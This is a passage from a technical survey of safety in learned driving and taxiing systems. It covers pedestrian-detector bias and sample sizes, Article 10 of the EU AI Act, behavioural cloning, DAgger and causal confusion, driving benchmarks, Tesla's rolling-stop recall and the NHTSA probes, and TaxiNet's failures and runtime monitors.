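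In a simulator, researchers can change one factor at a time. For *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024) filled a virtual town with one type of pedestrian, recorded about 1,000 images, and repeated this with other types and levels of fog. Their detector did worse on child-sized figures, while sex and skin tone made little difference. Close to the car, its confidence was about the same for children and adults, which supports the explanation that size and distance account for the gap. But the researchers measured confidence only for pedestrians the detector had found, and they had just one figure for each skin tone, with little more than the face and hands uncovered.

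The largest difference in recall between body sizes fell from 9.45 points in clear air to 4.95 in the thickest fog. The gap probably shrank because the detector was then failing on people of every size, in which case the smaller gap is not an improvement.

Pathiraja and colleagues got contradictory results on skin tone from real photographs. In the full set, the detector did better on lighter-skinned people. After they removed images showing people of several skin tones together, it did better on darker-skinned people by most measures. Detection evidently depends on who else is in the picture, and comparing group averages can make this look like an effect of skin tone.

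Detectors also miss people more often when something hides part of their body, which is called occlusion. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that hiding a joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, compared with 12.2 for the upper body and 4.7 for the head. A car bonnet one metre high leaves 70 centimetres of a 1.7-metre adult visible but only 10 centimetres of a 1.1-metre child. Li and colleagues excluded heavily hidden people, which made their labels more reliable but left out a situation that particularly disadvantages children.

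Wilson and colleagues repeated their skin-tone test without occluded people and still found a 12.5-point gap under the strict test. Their check on lighting was much weaker. At night the detector did better on darker-skinned people, but there were only 15 of them.

### How many people a test needs

A miss rate from a sample varies by chance. If the true miss rates of two groups are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the test contains *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, the typical chance error in the gap is

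*SE* = √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

A real gap must be about 2.8 times *SE* to have an 80% chance of being detected at the usual 5% significance level. The table gives the number of children needed to detect various gaps if a detector misses 10% of adults.

| Children's miss rate | Gap | Children needed with very many adults | Children needed with equally many adults |
|---|---|---|---|
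| 30% | 20 points | 41 | 59 |
| 20% | 10 points | 125 | 196 |
| 15% | 5 points | 400 | 682 |
| 12% | 2 points | 2,070 | 3,834 |
| 11% | 1 point | 7,675 | 14,731 |

Halving the gap to be detected roughly quadruples the number needed. Under these assumptions, the 591 children in Li and colleagues' data are enough to detect a gap of 4 points, so a gap of 20 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the night-time set contains only 68 children, enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 15 points or more. To detect a 2-point gap, Li and colleagues would need about 29,000 images with the same proportion of children.

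Wilson and colleagues estimate that confirming a 5-point gap in average precision would take a larger sample, with 12,000 lighter-skinned and 4,000 darker-skinned people, because their formula allows for the worst possible variation in the scores. They had 387 and 100, which they acknowledge is too few for high confidence. The gap appeared in every model they tried, which supports their finding. But they tested all the models on the same 100 darker-skinned people, so an unrepresentative sample could have skewed every result.

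The table is also somewhat optimistic, because ten children in one school group share the same light and background and so provide less information than ten children in different streets. Making many comparisons also produces false alarms. Testing eight detectors for gaps by age, sex and skin tone takes 24 comparisons, and about one of them would look significant by chance even if no gap existed.

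### Measured effects of the remedies

More training data can help every group without closing the gap. Kogure, Watabe and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Self-Trained Person Detection for Vulnerable Road Users*, trained a detector on about 3.5 million images labelled by software. Miss rates improved by up to 9.2% for adults, 8.5% for children and 6.5% for elderly people. By these best-case figures, adults gained the most, and they already had the most examples. Collecting more pictures of children might work better, but Brandão notes that privacy concerns and, in some countries, legal protections make this difficult.

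Wilson and colleagues used reweighting, which needs no new images, to make errors on darker-skinned people count more in training. With a weight of three, average precision under the strict test rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for darker-skinned people and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people. The gap narrowed only from 6.3 to 5.1 points, and higher weights did no better. Scores varied by 2 or 3 points between repeated training runs, so the narrowing may be due to chance.

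Additional training on street scenes can narrow one gap while widening another, which developers will miss if they check only the first. When Khoshkdahan and colleagues did this with the small YOLOv12, the gap between standing and walking poses fell from 12.6 to 6.8 points at the strictest confidence cut-off, but the gap between side and back views grew from 7.7 to 11.5.

To improve detection in the dark, Li and colleagues suggest brightening camera images before detection, or adding training images with altered brightness and contrast. They did not test either idea. Adding training images is probably more promising, provided that the altered images resemble real night images, because brightening cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded.

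Lidar supplies its own light, so it should depend much less on street lighting. Brandão considered it an open question whether lidar would reduce the age gap, and warned that its training data can be biased too. Lidar also hits smaller people with fewer beams. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, about ten hit a 1.7-metre adult at 50 metres, but only about six hit a 1.1-metre child.

### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

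The European Union's AI Act regulates training data. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires developers of high-risk AI systems to examine their data for gaps and for biases that could affect people's health and safety, and to take appropriate measures against the biases. Training, validation and test sets must be "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The sets must also take into account the place and setting where the system will operate.

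The article sets no minimum number of children and no maximum gap. A dataset could represent a street accurately and still contain too few wheelchair users to train or test a detector. Developers who want to measure gaps by ethnicity are also restricted, because data on ethnicity is specially protected. The unofficial guide *Article 10* explains that they may use such data to detect and correct bias only when strictly necessary and when other data, including synthetic data, would not suffice.

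Article 10 does not apply directly to most cars, because Article 2 exempts products covered by certain older EU laws, including the approval rules for motor vehicles, from most of the Act's requirements. The Commission must take those requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules on AI safety components. A robotaxi's pedestrian detector would face duties like those in Article 10 only once the vehicle rules include them.

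According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists itself, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Neither date by itself makes Article 10 binding on a car manufacturer.

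## Driving learned by copying human drivers

A model that learns to drive by copying people uses their steering and braking as labels, so it doesn't need annotators, unlike a pedestrian detector, which needs people to draw boxes around its training examples. But the model also learns whatever the drivers did badly, and it has no examples of situations they never got into.

### The driver's action as the label

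Behavioural cloning is supervised learning on recorded driving. Several times a second, the recording stores what the car's sensors measured and what the driver did. One example might pair a camera image, a speed of 12 metres per second and the route instruction "turn left" with the label "steer 3 degrees left and brake lightly". The training program adjusts a network until its actions match the drivers' as closely as possible. Engineers call the trained network a policy.

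Codevilla and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, found that cloned policies could carry out complex manoeuvres in unfamiliar environments without being programmed with those reactions. But the policies also suffered from biased training data, handled moving road users poorly, and varied unpredictably between training runs.

### Small errors and missing recoveries

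A car travelling at 50 km/h with its heading one degree off drifts sideways by about 24 centimetres a second. If it is 1.8 metres wide and starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane, it crosses the line after about 3.5 seconds. Good drivers correct such a drift almost at once, so their recordings contain few examples of a car half a metre off centre. A cloned policy that makes a small steering error soon reaches situations that the recordings hardly cover. It is likely to steer worse there, which takes it even further from the recorded situations.

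Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a policy makes *T* decisions during a drive, and in the situations that human drivers recorded it chooses a wrong action with probability *ε*. If each decision can cost at most 1 point, the total cost *J* satisfies

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(human) + *T*²*ε*.

The square arises because the policy has *T* opportunities to make its first mistake, and that mistake can spoil up to *T* decisions.

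At ten decisions a second, a ten-second drive has 100 decisions. With one error in 10,000 decisions, the bound is 100² × 0.0001 = 1 point. A one-minute drive has 600 decisions, so making the drive six times as long raises the bound to 36 points. This is a worst case, and a car that happens to drift back towards the centre of its lane loses far fewer points. But no better general bound is possible, because in some tasks the number of points lost does grow with the square of *T*.

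### How DAgger adds the missing situations

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". It works as follows:

1. Record an expert driver and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into, including its mistakes.
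3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, then keep the policy that performs best in a validation test.

If the first policy drifts towards the kerb, the second has examples of how to steer away from it. The bound then becomes

*J*(policy) ≤ *J*(human) + *uTε* + a constant.

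Here *ε* is the error rate in the situations that the learned policies reached, and *u* is the most harm that one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert needs two seconds, or 20 decisions, to get the car back on course, *u* is 20. The table leaves out the constant. Its last column allows for the likelihood that a policy makes more errors in awkward situations than in those good drivers recorded.

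| Length of drive | Cloning, *ε* = 0.0001 | DAgger, *ε* = 0.0001 | DAgger, *ε* = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 1 minute | 36 | 1.2 | 12 |
| 2 minutes | 144 | 2.4 | 24 |

With the higher error rate, DAgger's bound is worse for a ten-second drive but much better for longer drives. This advantage depends on the expert being able to recover from a mistake. If a single wrong action sends the car off a bridge, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound again grows with the square of *T*.

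DAgger also needs a lot of expert time. Every minute of driving in the example requires 600 answers, and a person watching a recording may find it hard to say exactly how far they would have turned the wheel. The number of rounds the proof requires grows roughly in proportion to *T*, or to its square if each round contains only a few drives. Engineers would normally stop much earlier and give up the guarantee.

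Partly trained policies also have to drive in the situations where they are most likely to fail. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless, but on a public road a safety driver would have to intervene. In early rounds, the expert can control the car part of the time, which avoids some of the worst mistakes. Developers can also create examples of recovery by shifting recorded camera images sideways and labelling them with the steering that would bring the car back.

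### When more information makes driving worse

A policy that copies human drivers can learn the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) gives the example of a camera that films both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking very well, because a driver who is braking now will usually still be braking a moment later. The policy can therefore learn to brake when the light is on and ignore a pedestrian in the road. Covering the dashboard forces the training program to use the view of the road instead.

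Training favours the wrong cue because a driver's previous action is nearly always the same as the next one. Suppose a driver brakes twice, for five seconds each time, in a 100-second recording with ten frames a second. The rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong only in the four frames where braking begins or ends, so it is right in 99.6% of the 1,000 frames. But a car that follows this rule on the road will never brake if it sets off without braking.

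Earlier camera frames reveal the previous action too, since they show how the car has been moving. De Haan and colleagues cite driving tests in which a network given earlier frames predicted recorded actions better than one given only the current frame. When driving, however, the network given earlier frames had about twice as many collisions and interventions.

In their own experiments, they added the previous action to the input of simple control tasks and printed it as a number on the screen of Atari games. Policies trained with this extra information played worse, although the rest of the picture was the same.

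Codevilla and colleagues found a related fault in stopped cars and called it the inertia problem. If a driver waits at a red light for 30 seconds, the recording contains about 300 stationary frames, and the driver accelerates only in the last one. A policy that receives the car's speed can learn that a stationary car should stay stationary. The car may then stay stopped after the light turns green.

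### Cures for causal confusion

De Haan and colleagues' remedy first separates the image into factors, such as the brake light and the pedestrian. It then trains a policy that can work with any subset of these factors, and finds the right subset by running the policy or consulting an expert. Ten factors already give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets. They tested this only in simplified settings and left realistic scenes to future work.

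Other fixes target a particular cue. Codevilla and colleagues trained their network to estimate the car's speed from the camera image as well as to drive, which encourages the network to use visual signs of speed. Removing the speed input would be simpler, but the policy would then have to estimate the car's speed from the images alone. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a method for policies that repeat their previous action. It trains the network to discard information about that action unless it helps to predict the next one. The method needs only existing recordings, so a partly trained policy never has to drive the car.

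Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, varied the state in which a task begins and used the results to decide which inputs to hide from the policy. They proved that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that influences the expert. They tested it on balancing a pole and controlling a simple arm, which are far easier than driving.

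DAgger also helps with causal confusion. When a policy stays stopped at a green light, the expert labels each stationary frame "accelerate", so low speed becomes a weaker predictor of waiting. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes DAgger as the general but expensive remedy, and notes that nobody has shown that any specialised fix works on another form of the problem. It also reports that researchers disagree about the cause. Some attribute the poor driving to the difference between the recorded situations and those the policy creates, which also makes small steering errors grow.

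### Planners that scored well without seeing the road

An open-loop test can easily miss causal confusion because it compares a policy's output with a recording without having the policy drive. Pfrommer and colleagues point out that policies with this problem have low errors on recordings but perform poorly once they are in control.

Many researchers nevertheless tested planners this way on nuScenes, the dataset from Boston and Singapore. The planner proposes a path for the next few seconds. Its L2 error is the average distance between the proposed positions and the positions the human driver reached. Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, trained a small network on only the car's own motion, such as its past path and speed. The network's average L2 error was about 20% lower than that of planners that used camera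 images or lidar data.

An invented test of 100 clips shows how this can happen. In 99 clips, the driver continues straight at 10 metres per second. In the last, a pedestrian steps out and the driver stops after 10 metres. A blind planner that always continues straight at that speed matches the driver exactly in the first 99 clips. In the last, it would hit the pedestrian, and after three seconds it is 20 metres too far along the road. Its average error at three seconds, across all 100 clips, is therefore 0.2 metres. A planner that brakes for the pedestrian but is 0.3 metres off in every clip gets a worse score.

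Planners with cameras can still rely mostly on the car's speed, acceleration and heading if they receive these as inputs. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reports that these inputs largely determined the planned path on the nuScenes dataset, and that the planners made less use of their sensors. It also reports that the ranking of planners depended heavily on the measure used to compare them.

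Open-loop tests still have some value. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) argues that the real problem is the choice of test data and measures, and that open-loop tests speed up development because they are fast. This defence is fair, since a test with many turns and sudden stops would have exposed the blind planner. But even well-chosen recordings cannot show whether a car recovers from its own steering errors, because the next frame always comes from the recorded human drive.

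### Closed-loop results in 2025 and 2026

Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, tests a driving policy in the CARLA simulator. According to *BLUE* (2026), it has 220 routes covering 44 types of situation, such as merging, overtaking and emergency braking, in 12 towns and 23 kinds of weather. The success rate is the share of routes that the car completes in time without a traffic violation. Each route's score is the percentage completed times a penalty factor for each violation, and the driving score is the average over all routes. A car that finishes a route with one collision (a factor of 0.6) and one red-light violation (0.7) scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42.

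Some recent driving models combine vision with a language model, which can describe the scene or reason about it before choosing an action. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) lists these results for such models:

| Model | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 78.84 | 57.73% |
| MindDrive | 78.04 | 55.09% |
| SpaceDrive+ | 78.02 | 55.11% |
| ORION | 77.74 | 54.62% |
| MindDriver | 65.48 | 39.55% |

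AutoVLA's success rate corresponds to 127 successes and 93 failures on the 220 routes. Its driving score looks considerably better because a failed route can still earn many points. With 220 routes, the typical chance error in a success rate near 55% is about 3 percentage points, so the order of the first four models means little. The list covers only models with a language component, so other end-to-end systems may score higher.

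A closed-loop score can hide bad driving too. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that Bench2Drive measures a car's speed relative to nearby traffic but leaves this out of the driving score, so a car could drive too slowly without losing points in that score. The benchmark's comfort measure, described in *Learning Agent-Centric Vision-Language-Action World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026), is the share of the drive that stays within limits on acceleration and turning. A car that never moves off because of the inertia problem would get a perfect comfort score.

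Bench2Drive's training drives come from a computer program controlling a simulated car, so researchers can learn little from the results about the habits that policies pick up from people. The simulated images also differ from real ones. Partly for these reasons, researchers combine several tests. *DRIFT* (2026), for example, reports results from Bench2Drive and from benchmarks built on real driving data. A fixed list of routes also can't adapt to a policy's weaknesses, whereas the scenario searches used on Apollo can.

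### Copied habits and a programmed rolling stop

Many drivers slow down at a stop sign but do not stop completely if the junction is empty. Suppose 70% of the drivers in a set of recordings roll through at 4 miles per hour and the other 30% stop. If training minimises the squared error in speed, the policy learns the average, 2.8 miles per hour, and never stops. A policy that learns the most common behaviour rolls through at 4 miles per hour. Like errors from a wrong labelling instruction, copied habits such as this and speeding remain when more data is added, and they improve the policy's score in an open-loop test against the same drivers.

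Engineers could remove the rolling stops from the training data. But the remaining examples might come mainly from junctions with cross traffic, and the policy could learn to stop only when another car is present. A hand-written rule that requires a full stop at every stop sign avoids this problem, as long as the perception system detects the sign.

Tesla, however, wrote a rule that permitted rolling stops. Its Full Self-Driving software (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates, but the driver must supervise it. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), the rule applied only if the car met seven conditions. Written as simplified code, with speeds in miles per hour, it was:

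```
if (enabled_in_settings and all_way_stop and speed < 5.6
        and no_relevant_moving_cars
        and no_relevant_pedestrians_or_cyclists
        and sufficient_visibility
        and all_speed_limits <= 30):
    continue_without_stopping()
else:
    stop_completely()
```

Tesla released this function in October 2020. In January 2022, the company met twice with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and then recalled 53,822 cars to switch the function off with a software update. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it.

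The code did what its programmers intended, so the fault was in the requirement, and Avižienis and colleagues would classify it as a bad decision. A reviewer could have found it by comparing the conditions with traffic law, which requires a complete stop. The repair was also easy to confirm. If a network had learned the same behaviour from drivers, engineers would have had to retrain it or add a separate rule, because there would have been no such function to switch off.

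In 2023, Tesla recalled 362,758 cars because its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software could drive unsafely around intersections and did not always obey speed limits, as Fortune (2023) reported. Since Tesla switched to an end-to-end neural network in 2024, it has been harder for people outside the company to determine the cause of a violation.

### The investigation into Tesla's traffic violations

In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations by an estimated 2,882,566 Teslas equipped with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most reports concerned cars that drove through red lights or entered lanes for oncoming traffic. Six crashes involved a car that entered an intersection on red. Several incidents occurred at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland,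 so the problem may be repeatable there. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since acted to address it.

Copied habits are a doubtful explanation for some of these cases, because at least some cars stopped completely at the red light and then drove on, which human drivers seldom do deliberately. Sina's Chinese-language article *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026) says investigators inferred that the cars had made a wrong decision rather than failed to recognise the light, but NHTSA's opening document does not draw this conclusion. A car might have misread the signal, responded to the light for another lane, or learned to move off when neighbouring cars did.

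NHTSA has asked Tesla for data that could help distinguish these explanations. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) asks for a timeline of each crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must include how the software classified the traffic signal, whether this was correct, and what the car planned to do. NHTSA also asked how many miles cars had driven with FSD. By December 2025, it had 62 complaints, 14 reports submitted under its crash-reporting order and 4 media reports, but it cannot calculate a violation rate from these without the mileage.

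Tesla needed more time to answer NHTSA's information request. In January, the company still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA moved the deadline for information on tests and software changes to 13 April (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). In early September, according to Sina, the investigation was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of NHTSA's process, and had not led to a recall. A separate investigation into how FSD handles poor visibility had already moved to the next stage, an engineering analysis.

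A newer complaint alleges that Tesla's driverless Robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) records a petition, supported by three videos, for an investigation of about 1,000 vehicles. The petition does not establish the cause. The cars could have learned to speed from human drivers, who commonly do so, but a missed sign or an outdated map could have the same effect. NHTSA has until about 21 January 2027 to decide whether to investigate, according to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026).

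## TaxiNet: finding, retraining and monitoring a network that steers aircraft on the ground

Boeing built TaxiNet, a research prototype, to keep a taxiing aircraft on the runway centreline. Like a network that copies drivers, it learned from labelled images, but its labels came from the aircraft's exact position in a flight simulator. This kept annotators' mistakes and drivers' habits out of the training data. The developers still had to choose which scenes to record, and several of TaxiNet's failures probably came from scenes they left out.

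A camera on the right wing films the runway ahead. From each image, the network estimates how far the aircraft is from the centreline and how far its heading is off. A short hand-written controller turns the two estimates into a steering angle. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) gives the formula for a small version of TaxiNet:

steering angle = −0.74 *p* − 0.44 *θ*

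Here *p* is the estimated distance from the line and *θ* the estimated heading error. The minus signs make the controller steer the aircraft back towards the line. Suppose the aircraft is 3 metres to the right of the line, but the network estimates that it is on the line and pointing straight ahead. Both terms are then zero, so the controller keeps the wheel straight.

### Four thousand simulated runs

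Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested whether TaxiNet met this requirement with VerifAI, a toolkit that generates scenes, runs them in a simulator and checks each run against a requirement. Boeing did not at first tell the researchers at Berkeley which images it had used for training, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps.

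Each run lasted 30 seconds and began with a different combination of six values:

- a position up to 8 metres left or right of the centreline
- a position up to 2,000 metres along the runway
- a heading up to 30 degrees off
- one of six types of cloud
- the amount of rain
- a time between 6 am and 6 pm.

Many runs therefore started outside the 1.5-metre limit, so Fremont and colleagues gave the aircraft ten seconds to get within it and required it to stay there afterwards. They scored each run as roughly 1.5 minus the aircraft's largest distance from the line, in metres, after those ten seconds. A largest distance of 1.2 metres gives a score of 0.3, and 6 metres gives −4.5.

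TaxiNet met the requirement in only 55.2% of about 4,000 random runs. In 9.1% of the runs, the aircraft left the runway.

### Dim light, a crossing runway and the aircraft's own shadow

To find the causes, the researchers plotted the scores against the starting conditions. TaxiNet consistently failed in the early morning, when the light was dim. The aircraft also veered off the runway when it started about 1,350 to 1,500 metres along, where the median score fell to −32. Another runway crosses there and interrupts the centreline and edge markings.

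A third pattern was harder to explain. On clear days TaxiNet did badly between 2 and 3 pm, even though the image was bright and the network did very well at noon. It did better at that hour under dark clouds. Fremont and colleagues compared the images and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. When they repeated the clear-sky runs with shadows switched off in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than the plots, because only the shadow had changed.

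The researchers also reran the failed cases with the true position in place of the network's estimates. The controller then met the requirement every time, so the network had caused all the failures. It would have been very hard to rule them out in advance with a proof like those for ACAS Xu, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels are pictures of a runway.

### What retraining repaired, and what it made worse

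Fremont and colleagues first trained new networks on the same number of images as before, but of different scenes. They then took the network trained on random scenes and trained it further, with 20% more images of various kinds.

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original selection | 55% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes | 82% | 3.9% |
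| Evenly spread scenes | 83% | 0.6% |
| Extra weight on the intersection and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |
| Random scenes, plus 20% more random scenes | 85% | not given |
| Random scenes, plus 20% from conditions that often caused failures | 82% | not given |
| Random scenes, plus 20% from the intersection | 73% | not given |

Random sampling misses some combinations of conditions by chance, which probably explains why training on evenly spread scenes kept more aircraft on the runway. Retraining also made performance consistent throughout the day and in each type of cloud.

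The intersection remained a problem. When the researchers gave it extra weight, aircraft rarely left the runway there but still typically strayed several metres. The network also became worse on the rest of the runway, probably because images of the intersection had replaced other scenes in a training set of fixed size. Adding intersection images without removing any others worked even worse, reducing the success rate from 82% to 73%.

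The best network still failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system. The rise from 55% also somewhat overstates the benefit of retraining, because the new networks learned from scenes drawn from the same ranges as the tests, while Boeing's original images had probably covered fewer conditions. All the runs took place on one runway in one simulator.

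Some conditions stay difficult even when the training data cover them well. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar small network for a hypothetical system that straightens an aircraft after touchdown. The table gives the network's mean squared error, with position and heading errors added together.

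| Training images | Error in the afternoon | Error at night |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon only | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Night only | 71.1 | 21.6 |
| Morning, afternoon, overcast and night | 3.7 | 15.7 |

Night scenes made up a quarter of the combined training set, yet the error at night was four to six times as large as in the other conditions. More night images might help. An operator could also ban the system's use at night, but something on board would have to enforce the ban.

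### Simplex: a complex controller with a simple backup

Engineers who cannot remove every fault from a network can restrict what it is able to do. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts, which work like this in an aircraft with TaxiNet:

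1. The complex controller, here the network and its steering formula, proposes a command. Nobody has verified it completely.
2. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to cross a safety limit.
3. A simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, stands ready with a safe command such as full braking.
4. A switch passes on the complex controller's command unless the monitor raises an alarm, in which case it passes on the backup's. It can return control to the network once the danger is over.

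The aircraft can then stay safe despite a wrong estimate, if the monitor reacts in time and the backup works and is switched on. The factory emergency braking was switched off in the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Simplex remains the standard starting point. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) builds on it because neither testing nor verification before release can guarantee that a system will meet only the situations its designers anticipated.

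The switching rule has to leave enough room for the backup to act. If the brakes respond after a delay *t* and then slow the aircraft at a rate *a*, an aircraft at speed *v* stops after a distance

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*²/(2*a*).

If the aircraft is heading away from the centreline at an angle *θ*, it moves *d* × sin *θ* sideways before it stops. To keep it within a limit *L*, the monitor must raise the alarm before the aircraft is *L* − *d* × sin *θ* from the centreline. The table assumes a delay of 1 second, braking at 2 metres per second squared and a heading 10 degrees off the centreline. The 10-metre limit is an invented distance at which the wheels would leave the runway.

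| Speed | Stopping distance | Sideways movement | Latest alarm for a 10 m limit | Latest alarm for a 1.5 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3.0 m | 0.5 m | 9.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 5 m/s | 11.3 m | 2.0 m | 8.0 m | impossible |
| 10 m/s | 35.0 m | 6.1 m | 3.9 m | impossible |

At 5 metres per second and this angle, braking cannot keep the aircraft within Boeing's 1.5-metre limit, because the aircraft would cross it even if the alarm came while it was still on the centreline. A monitor can keep the aircraft on the runway at that speed, or slow it down before it gets into difficulty. Any error in the monitor's position estimate reduces the margin further, so if the estimate can be wrong by 1 metre, the alarm has to come 1 metre earlier.

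### Trials of monitors on TaxiNet

Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, added a monitoring system to Boeing's taxiing software. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes three ways the system estimated the aircraft's distance from the centreline without the network. One added up GPS velocity measurements, another found the painted line with conventional edge detection, and the third used an inertial unit when neither of the others was available. The software used whichever estimate it rated most accurate.

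It then compared the aircraft's current position and predicted stopping point with the limits, and commanded "normal", "slow" or "halt". As the table above shows, a slower aircraft needs less room to stop. Slowing down also gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids needless stops on the runway.

To test the arrangement, Collins deliberately trained networks badly. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 pm, while another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitoring system intervened in both cases and kept the aircraft safe. Cofer gives no error rates, so the demonstration shows that the design can work but not how reliably. He also asks whether engineers can always build a monitor and backup that are easier to verify than the network.

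In *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021) trained the monitor on data from 500 simulations. They labelled each moment by whether the aircraft would mostly stay within 2.5 metres of the line shortly afterwards, then fitted a decision tree to predict that label from the weather, the time of day and the starting position. The tree did not use the camera image, which could mislead both the network and the monitor.

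This monitor mainly raised alarms on clear afternoons, so it had learned the shadow's effect from the data. But the aircraft still left the runway near the markings 1,000 feet (305 metres) from the runway's start, where long black skid marks covered the centreline. The tree had no information about skid marks. After Torfah and colleagues added this information, a new tree raised an alarm after ten time steps on the marks, and a simulated human pilot steered the aircraft back to the centre.

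Fremont and colleagues at first varied a tyre mark too, but removed it from their tests because it had a negligible effect. A single mark is evidently much less harmful than a long stretch of them. Their retrained network also had trouble in the first 400 metres of the runway, possibly because of skid marks. The monitor got the positions of the marks from the simulator, whereas a real aircraft would need an up-to-date map or another sensor to locate them.

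Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish monitors that check the operating conditions, monitors that reject inputs unlike the training data, and monitors that look for anomalies in the network's internal state or output. Torfah and colleagues' decision trees check the operating conditions. Collins compared inputs with the training data to help decide when the network could resume control. Collins's position estimates fit none of these categories, because they check the aircraft rather than the network. They can catch a wrong steering command whatever its cause, but only after the aircraft has begun to drift.

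### Missed dangers and needless stops

A monitor can miss a danger or intervene when there is none. Torfah and colleagues adjusted the training of their tree so that it missed fewer cases in which the aircraft left the runway, though it also gave more false alarms. They advise against going too far, because people tend to ignore a monitor that raises too many alarms.

Measured error rates for runtime monitors are scarce. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a monitor for an aircraft taxiing at 5 metres per second in the X-Plane flight simulator. The monitor's designers choose in advance how much risk to tolerate. At a tolerance of 5%, the monitor hardly ever triggered the backup needlessly, and at 10%, the aircraft violated none of its limits.

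Like the Patriot in Iraq, a taxiing monitor would work where real dangers are rare, so most of its alarms could be false. Suppose one taxi run in 1,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 95% of the dangerous runs but also stops 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 runs it would make 95 justified stops and 999 needless ones, and miss 5 dangerous runs. Tests can hide this problem. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (2024) tested a monitor for a small version of TaxiNet on data that deliberately included many safety violations, which were needed to measure missed dangers. In ordinary service, a larger share of the alarms would be false.

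A monitor can also correctly detect a network's mistake without improving safety, if the mistake would have been harmless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) therefore recommends running the same simulated scenario with and without the monitor, then comparing the accidents it prevented with the operating time lost because of it.

### Twenty-seven programs and one million tests

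A monitor helps less if it fails in the same situations as the network. Suppose the network fails in 14% of runs, as the best retrained one did, and the monitor is wrong in 5%. If these failures are independent, both fail in 0.14 × 0.05 = 0.7% of runs. If the monitor is wrong only in runs where the network fails, both fail in 5%.

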